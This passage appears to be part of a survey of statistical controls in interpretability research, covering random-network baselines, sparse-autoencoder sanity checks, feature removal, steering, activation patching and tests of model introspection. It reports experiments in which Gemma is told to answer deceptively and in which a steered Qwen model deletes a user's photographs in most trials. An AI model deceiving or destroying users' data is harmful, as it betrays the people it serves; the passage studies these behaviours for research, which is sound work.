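The probes' results show that the names alone contain enough information to reach the models' scores. The results don't fairly compare the abilities of probes and models, because the probes had 450 training examples and the models had only 30.

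These controls remove the evidence for access to internal states, but they don't show that models lack it. The shuffled labels define an arbitrary direction among thousands of units, and a few hundred examples may be too few to learn it even with full access to the activations. Singh and colleagues draw the same limited conclusion, and also argue that passing the input-only control would not establish introspection, since ordinary sentiment analysis also uses hidden states.

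### Rotated activations

Random rotations test whether individual units are special. In a comparison by de Varda and colleagues, correlations were a few hundredths higher for the original units than for random axes. The control is useless for scores that rotation doesn't change, such as linear CKA or the accuracy of a linear probe with the usual penalty on squared weights.

For autoencoder features, the equivalent control is a set of random directions. A random direction is as likely to point towards an activation vector as away from it, so about half of all random directions are active on any given token. A fair comparison therefore has to match the number of features. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical trial prediction, fitted the same sparse probe to autoencoder features and to random directions. The probe kept 107 autoencoder features and 408 random directions, and the autoencoder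 features scored higher even when the comparison used only the 107 strongest random directions.

### Untrained and partly re-randomised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Some voxels appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many voxels without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with a language model. It runs 300 IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averages each layer's vectors over the tokens, and correlates the main directions of variation with whether a review is positive. Several of the correlations have p-values below 0.05. A simple probe on the same activations also predicts sentiment better than chance.

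A correction for multiple tests would be expected to remove the correlations, but it wouldn't remove the probe's success, which is a real effect. Each word still has its own vector in an untrained network, so the average vector depends on which words the review contains. The probe can learn that some of those words are common in bad reviews. To find out what training added, a researcher has to compare the trained network with random ones:

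1. Compute the score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as probe accuracy, on the trained network.
2. Draw $B$ new sets of random weights for the same architecture, and repeat the whole analysis on each network.
3. Count the random networks that score at least $T_{\text{obs}}$, add 1, and divide by $B+1$.

The formula is the same as the permutation test's, with random networks in place of shuffled ratings. Twenty networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since $1/21\approx0.048$. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses 100 networks for each of three probing tasks.

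| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 film reviews, BERT | Every layer is better, by a wide margin | No layer is distinguishable, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers are better, by a much smaller margin |
| Latitude and longitude of places, Pythia-160M | The input embeddings alone give $R^2\approx0.45$ | The final layers are better, by about 25 standard deviations |

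The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With averaged vectors and 1,000 reviews, word choice may already supply most of what a linear probe can find. The paper similarly warns that the other layers do contain part-of-speech information, but the embeddings supply much of it. In the geography task, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Those random layers lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38, while the trained layers slightly improved on the random ones. The gap is 25 standard deviations mainly because the random networks differ so little from one another.

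How the model is randomised also matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. For the largest model, explanations of autoencoder features scored about as well on the randomised versions as on the trained one. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's starting weights did. For the smallest models, explanations scored higher on the trained version.

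A further control fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, and the scores fell to near chance. Because this control used the same kind of test, the result also suggests that the scorers weren't exploiting the position of the marks.

One measure, the range of tokens a feature responds to, did separate the trained models from the randomised ones. This range was wider in later layers of the trained models, whereas most features of the randomised models responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A high explanation score for a random network can therefore be accurate, because "responds to the word *parcel*" correctly describes a very simple feature.

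#### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds, which have different remedies:

- Estimation error. The answer changes with the random seed or the dataset, or the researcher has run thousands of tests without a correction. Ordinary statistics deals with this.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the allowed type fits badly, as a linear probe would if a layer encoded anger along a curve.
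- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between the measurement and the claim. For example, a researcher shows that a probe can decode anger and reports that the network computes it. Null models catch much of this.

The untrained BERT combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems and illustrates it with a small example. Two units, A and B, each copy the input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off A changes nothing, because B still produces the right output, and the same holds with the units exchanged. "Only A matters" and "only B matters" therefore both fit. Comparing the trained network with random ones doesn't distinguish these explanations, because the trained network contains both routes. Two more interventions rule them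 both out. With $X=0$, setting A to 1 makes the output 1, whereas the output would stay 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 refutes "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves the explanation that both units matter.

#### Objections

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistics. The paper replies that most improvements so far, such as limits on probe capacity and random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced one case at a time. Others hold that a network implements one true algorithm and that the task is to find it. That may be so, but the evidence still has to single out that algorithm, which is the question of identifiability. Preferring simple explanations doesn't always help, because competing algorithms can be equally simple. Still others treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function. The paper accepts this for claims about association,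 but points out that many claims in the field are about what a component does.

The hardest objection to answer is the pragmatic view that an explanation is good if it is useful. The paper argues that a test of usefulness without a null model or an error estimate can still produce spurious findings ("dead salmons"). This is convincing when someone attributes the usefulness to what the network learned. But if a company only wants to flag angry messages, an untrained network that does it well is a good tool.

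The paper's requirements do not apply to exploratory work, studies of what people understand from an explanation, or systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The paper calls the comparison with random networks a low bar.

### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

A randomised network tests whether the network's training matters. To test whether the autoencoder's training matters, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and held parts of the autoencoder at random values. Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate these two controls, because they challenge different sources of apparent interpretability. Korznikov and colleagues used three baselines:

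- Frozen decoder. The feature directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- Soft-frozen decoder. Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point has to stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder. The weights that determine which inputs activate a feature stay random, and the decoder and the activation threshold learn.

Each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 features, about 160 of them active on each token. The causal editing test replaces the features of one word with those of another, such as Paris with Tokyo. It checks whether the model now places the city in Japan while its other answers about Paris stay the same.

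| Autoencoder (BatchTopK type, layer 12) | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Probe on five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline in the study matched the trained autoencoders on every measure. The study's main claim is that the baselines match them on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72), but the probing and editing figures come from different baselines. The trained autoencoders were significantly better at explaining variance in all 30 comparisons, at one-feature probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

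The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with any other direction that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that soft-frozen directions have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

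The frozen encoder is the most informative baseline when searching for a match, because its features respond to random combinations of units. A single such feature still predicted concepts with 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Almost any concept will correlate with some of the 73,728 random features. A trained autoencoder's 72% accuracy should therefore be compared with 64% as well as 50%.

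#### Replies

Later work has mostly accepted the result and looked for better measures. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, concludes from this and related studies that the field's current tools can't distinguish a trained autoencoder from a matched baseline, except partly where the true features are known independently.

Part of the problem is noise in the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the standard tests on one fixed autoencoder with different random seeds. For one-feature probing, two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 before the difference was reliable. The gap between the trained autoencoder and the best baseline in the table is 0.03, so a single run of each could easily miss a real difference of that size. A version with 113 datasets instead of five needed a difference of only 0.004, so repeating the sanity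 checks with it would be much more informative.

Two other measures separate trained from random more clearly. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) found that autoencoders with random decoders used more active features and still left more variance unexplained, in every setting it tested. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The explanations of their features scored well, but the features didn't recur in autoencoders trained from another seed. A recurring feature can still have the wrong description, so checking for recurrence only supplements the other checks.

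### Planted signals

A method may find nothing because it is not sensitive enough. An easy check is to invent a rating for each message, multiply a fixed direction by it, and add the result to that message's stored activations. Repeating this at several strengths shows the weakest signal the method can detect. Detecting a planted signal as strong as the one in Jia's L-PACT study would not show that the method can detect weak ones.

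Korznikov and colleagues built artificial 100-unit activations from 3,200 planted features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 features to learn. When some planted features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

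This test is severe. By the rule of thumb from Barin-Pacela and colleagues' work, ignoring constant factors, recovering 3,200 features with 20 active requires about 100 units with a nonlinear method and nearly 700 with a linear one. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the equally common features were still recoverable. Its advantage didn't carry over to Gemma, where frozen TopK autoencoders again came close to trained ones. The experiment is good evidence that explained variance doesn't measure feature recovery, but it doesn't show what share of features autoencoders miss in real models.

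Planted features can also expose a bad test. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features and compared each benchmark's scores with the true quality of the autoencoders. One benchmark, which measures how well removing features corrects a biased probe, ranked better autoencoders lower when it removed many features at once. On Gemma, the same benchmark and a related one gave lower scores as training went on. But artificial activations contain no language, so Chanin couldn't check explanation scores or causal editing this way, and those are two of the four measures on which the random baselines did well.

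Researchers can also train a behaviour into a real language model, which produces a "model organism". *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that how easily interpretability methods detect the behaviour depends strongly on how the researchers trained it in. Success on one model organism is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the same behaviour in a model that acquired it another way. To tell detections from noise, the study applied its test for one behaviour to models trained to have an unrelated one, which gave only seven control scores per threshold. The score for models with the tested behaviour was above all seven at some thresholds and below several of them at others.

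## Testing whether the model uses what was found

Suppose the chat model apologises more often when customers are angry, and one layer contains two features, one that follows the tone of the message and one that follows whether the customer is reporting a fault. Most angry messages report faults, so both features predict the anger ratings and the apologies. If later layers use only the fault feature, the tone feature doesn't contribute to the apologies, but a researcher can't tell that from its held-out score. The researcher has to change the tone feature while the model runs and see whether the replies change, either by removing the feature, adding more of it, or replacing its value with the value from another message.

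### Removing a feature

If $w$ is a direction of length 1, then $h'=h-(h\cdot w)\,w$ is the activation vector with everything along that direction removed. One such step is rarely enough, because other directions may carry the same information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated it as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
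2. Remove the directions that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and continue until no probe beats guessing the most common value by more than one point.
4. Let the model continue from the changed activations, and measure how its behaviour changes.

The experiment had two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the model the labels for the removed property, retrained its last part and checked whether accuracy recovered, which would mean that the damage came from losing that property. The tests used the activations that feed BERT's word-prediction layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted words visible in its input with about 94% accuracy.

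| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
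| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing gives, yet removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. But when the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weak because the procedure removed 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as destructive.

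*LEACE* (2023) avoids most of this collateral damage by erasing all linearly readable information about a property in one calculated step. For part of speech, the matching control was a random projection that removed only 18 dimensions. Erasing part of speech before layer 8 barely changed BERT's word predictions, and erasing it at layer 11 hurt them most, although probes read part of speech best at earlier layers.

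#### When the information survives

Many researchers remove only the direction that a probe found. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why neither a large effect nor a small one is then conclusive. Suppose a layer stores the same value $y$ in two units, so that $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first. Removing the first unit leaves $(0,y)$, from which a new probe recovers $y$ perfectly. The model's accuracy collapses if it reads the first unit and doesn't change if it reads the second, even though $y$ is still available in both cases.

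Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a refitted probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In a pretrained model of the Mamba type (an alternative to the transformer), removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy on the odd-or-even task by only 0.02%. When Jiang kept removing directions until no linear probe worked, the model lost almost all of its accuracy. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by less than 3%. Refitting the probe after each removal is a quick way to check whether the information is gone, though it can't detect information stored nonlinearly.

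#### When another component takes over

Removing a feature can also have little effect because another part of the model compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers switch off one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examines single attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer that each move information between tokens. It compares each head's direct contribution to the output with the change in output when that head is removed. The difference measures how much the rest of the model compensated. This happened for many heads in later layers, though imperfectly. So if removing a feature has no effect, the model can work without it but may still normally use it.

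#### Removing what a probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe's weights reveal which features affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false statements deceptively, and ranked 16,384 autoencoder features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction lined up with a truth probe and once by how strongly a small change in the feature moved the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in the two rankings had 22 in common, compared with about 2 expected by chance.

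Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. The output was always a valid "True" or "False", so the flips were not a general breakdown. The larger effect of the shared set was expected, because the second ranking selects features for their influence on the answer. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to which features influenced the answer. On statements kept out of the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared set and 8.5% for the probe-only set, so the probe-only features also affected some answers.

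The direction of the flips also limits the claim. Removing the features changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 statements, and 86 of those answers went from "True" to "False". The features had pushed the model towards answering "True", and removing them didn't make it more honest.

### Steering along a feature

Steering tests whether more of a feature produces more of the behaviour:

1. Take a direction, for example the difference-of-means direction for anger.
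2. While the model reads calm messages, add a multiple of the direction to the activations.
3. Record how often the model apologises at several strengths, including negative ones.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length.

A random direction of equal length may disturb the output much less than the feature's direction. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) used a stricter control by rescaling random directions until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the tested direction did, to within 3%. If the behaviour changes equally under this control, the change is a response to disruption.

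Steering can mislead because it may push the model much further than any real input does. If angry and calm messages differ by 2 along the direction, but the model apologises only after 20 is added, the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary messages. Strong steering can also garble the model's output. Failure to steer is informative when a probe reads the variable easily. *Representation Without Control* (2026) cites evidence that a direction can encode a variable without governing later choices, and treats reading and steering together as a stronger test than either alone.

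### Exchanging a value between two inputs

An exchange uses a value that the model produced itself. Run the model on an angry message A and a calm message B, and store both activation vectors. Then rerun B with A's value along the direction:

$$h_B'=h_B+\big((h_A-h_B)\cdot w\big)\,w$$

Researchers can test a direction by swapping the model's activations along it between an angry customer's message and a calm one. If the model then apologises to the calm customer, changing the activations along that direction is enough to change its response. The general method is called activation patching. One control makes the same swap along random directions. Another swaps activations along the original direction between two equally angry messages, which should change nothing.

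An exchange can still succeed through a dormant pathway, a route that real inputs don't activate. Suppose unit $a$ is 1 for angry messages and −1 for calm ones, but no later layer uses it. Unit $b$ is 0 for every message, but would cause an apology if it rose. Exchanging along $w=(1,1)/\sqrt2$ turns the calm message's $(-1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, and the model apologises. The direction looks like the model's code for anger, although $a$ has no effect and $b$ never varies. Exchanging each unit separately would expose the mistake in this example. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated dormant pathways and that Wu and colleagues disputed how common they are. Using a single direction avoids the trivial matches that non-linear alignment maps allow, but it doesn't rule out dormant pathways.

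The state $(0,1)$ also never arises from any message. Exchanges often create such states, even when both values are ordinary. Suppose real activations fill a disc of radius 1, and an exchange combines the first coordinate of $(0.9,0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0,0.9)$. The result, $(0.9,0.9)$, is outside the disc, 1.27 from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that exhaustive exchanges of this kind must eventually produce states outside the normal range, and finds the same effect in practice across several kinds of intervention.

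*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score other models' answers), checks whether patched activations are unusual. It records the mean and covariance of each component's activations on normal inputs, then flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, exceeds 2. Ordinary activations with $d$ numbers have a distance of about $\sqrt d$, so the threshold for long vectors should be based on the distances of unpatched activations. The library treats a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference. This rule identifies suspicious results but can't show that a large effect is false.

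### Do self-reports follow the state?

Self-reports are a demanding test because the researcher must relate an internal state, the model's behaviour, and what the model says about the state. *Don't Ask* found that asking a model to rate a state changes that state. With injection, the researcher instead creates a known state and checks whether the model's report reflects it.

#### Injecting a concept

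Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- Accuracy. The report describes the state correctly.
- Grounding. If the state were different, the report would change accordingly.
- Internality. The state's influence on the report doesn't run through words the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation. The report comes from an internal representation of the state itself. A mere impulse to say "love" that completes the sentence "I am thinking about love" doesn't count.

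Lindsey made a vector for a word by recording a Claude model's activations on a request to talk about that word and subtracting the average activations for other words. He told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one, and added the vector to its activations while it read the question and answered. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injection before mentioning the word. The last condition is meant to test internality, which requires that the model not infer the injection from reading its own output.

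In tests with 50 random words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. The success rate depended strongly on the layer. Across 100 trials without an injection, no production model falsely reported one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections made the model fixate on the concept or produce garbled text.

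The same vectors didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, which rules out a general shift towards agreement. Random vectors worked only when they were much longer, and then in 9 of 100 trials. At a suitable strength, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, but the words the model named followed no pattern. Detecting a change may therefore be a separate ability from identifying it. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

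These experiments show that the model's internal state caused its report in a minority of trials. As Lindsey acknowledges, they test the fourth criterion only indirectly, by asking a question that the injected concept doesn't directly answer.

#### Steering through the prompt alone

In Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a third condition to separate the two claims. They use a "gaslight" prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must keep mentioning it, but they do not alter its activations.

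Four of the five open models often called prompt-only trials injections. When Gemma-3-27B could answer only "injected" or "not injected", it reported an injection on none of the normal trials, 10.9% of real injections and 48.5% of prompt-only trials. Llama-3.1-8B did so on 19.6% of normal trials, 35.8% of real injections and 32.9% of prompt-only trials. The fifth model, Qwen2.5-72B, almost never reported an injection.

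The researchers then offered "the prompt manipulated me" as a third answer. Llama-3.1-70B still didn't separate the two kinds of manipulation reliably. With one wording, it labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation. But it labelled only 17% of prompt-only trials as injections, so its answers contained some information about the source. The rates varied widely between concepts.

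Singh and colleagues' critique weakens the claim that a model's reports track interventions on its activations specifically. It leaves open whether the reports track the model's internal state. An insistent prompt also changes the activations, so "something is pushing me towards this concept" could be accurate whether the cause is a prompt or a direct intervention. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used.

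Even a perfect score would not meet the fourth criterion, because a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector is unusually long could detect injections without representing them as injections. Better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to several relevant kinds of abnormality, that the model also uses to hedge or correct its answers, and that experimenters can distinguish from a simple cue such as vector length.

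#### An injected pain direction

Ferrara's study measured internal state, behaviour and self-report together. Earlier work by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other sensations. Ferrara steered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B by adding this direction. He also tested the two Qwen models with adapters (small sets of added weights) that reduce the trained denial of feelings. The steered models answered neutral tasks, then chose one of five descriptions of any change: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, or nothing.

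Each report had several controls. A sham run added no direction, and matched random directions were used to test whether the model was just responding to disruption. In a text-only condition, the model saw its own altered answer while the direction was switched off, so any advantage of the full condition had to come from the internal state.

The pain direction changed behaviour. Qwen2.5-32B without its adapter was given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80% of trials under the pain direction, 29% under the sadness direction, 22.5% under a random direction of the same length and none in the sham run. When the alternative was a switch connected to nothing, the rate was 56% under both the pain and sadness directions, so whether pain had a larger effect than sadness depended on the choice offered. A probe at the point where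 the report begins separated pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy.

Injecting an emotion almost never led the models to name it in their reports. In the 7B and 8B models, Ferrara compared 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 trials in each. In 106 of them, no report named the emotion when it was injected but not when the model had only the text. The other two had one such trial each. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials.

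Ferrara also kept the direction switched on through the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the earlier work, no configuration named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, he compared each model's reports about itself with its judgements, under the same steering, of a neutral passage written by someone else. Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself and in 38.3% of its judgements of the passage, which shows that steering affected its judgements about emotion in general. Only the 7B Qwen model with its adapter named pain significantly more often in reports about itself than in judgements of the passage, by 2.2 percentage points. Reports of sadness and fear exceeded this control in 6 of 20 comparisons, by 2 to 30 points.

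A trained adapter named the state correctly on every held-out task, so the information was available. But when Ferrara trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five new ones, the adapters named the new directions in 0% to 6% of trials with the wording used in training. Training may have created a connection between the state and the report that the original models lacked.

The study also relies on the researchers' label for the direction. Under the pain direction, Llama completed "I feel" with words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and never with words for physical pain. If the direction represents self-reproach, "pain" would be the wrong answer. A wrong label can't explain the main result, because Qwen2.5-32B without its adapter always reported that nothing had changed. Such a report is therefore poor evidence that a state is absent, since a model can give it even when the state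 affects behaviour and a probe can read it.

#### The heads behind correct reports

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used exchanges to trace how a correct report arises. The prompt lists ten words. The researchers either add a concept vector at one of the words or change nothing, and the model must name the position or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't infer the injection from what it has already written, and no second model has to judge the reply.

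They swapped the outputs of attention heads between a run with an injection and a clean run of the same prompt. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model names a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it names.

| Mean over six ways of labelling the positions | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position named after an injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
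| "None" after an injection, nothing exchanged | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| "None" after an injection, gate heads set to clean values | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| The same, with router heads supplied from an injected run | 76.3% | 53.9% | 73.7% |
| Some position named in a clean run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Some position named in a clean run, gate heads set to injected values | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

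In a crossed test, the gate heads' values came from an injection at one position and the router heads' values from an injection at another. The answer matched the injection position used for the router heads in 38% to 40% of trials and the one used for the gate heads in 3% to 5%. Random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers had smaller effects than the chosen gate heads.

With random directions of the same length as the concept vectors, the models identified the correct position at most 6.7% of the time, below the 10% expected from guessing. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against the models having a general anomaly detector. But the comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 vocabulary words that the models had localised best on separate prompts and didn't filter the random directions. Lindsey's random vectors did cause some reports once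 they were long enough.

The experiment identifies components that turn an internal change into a correct report, the kind of mechanistic evidence Singh and colleagues had asked for. It doesn't show that those components represent the change as a fact about the model. The experiment also suggests how a state can be readable but unreported, since clean gate heads kept the answer at "none" even when the router heads carried the position. Neither Zou and colleagues nor Ferrara tested whether similar heads suppress reports of the pain direction.
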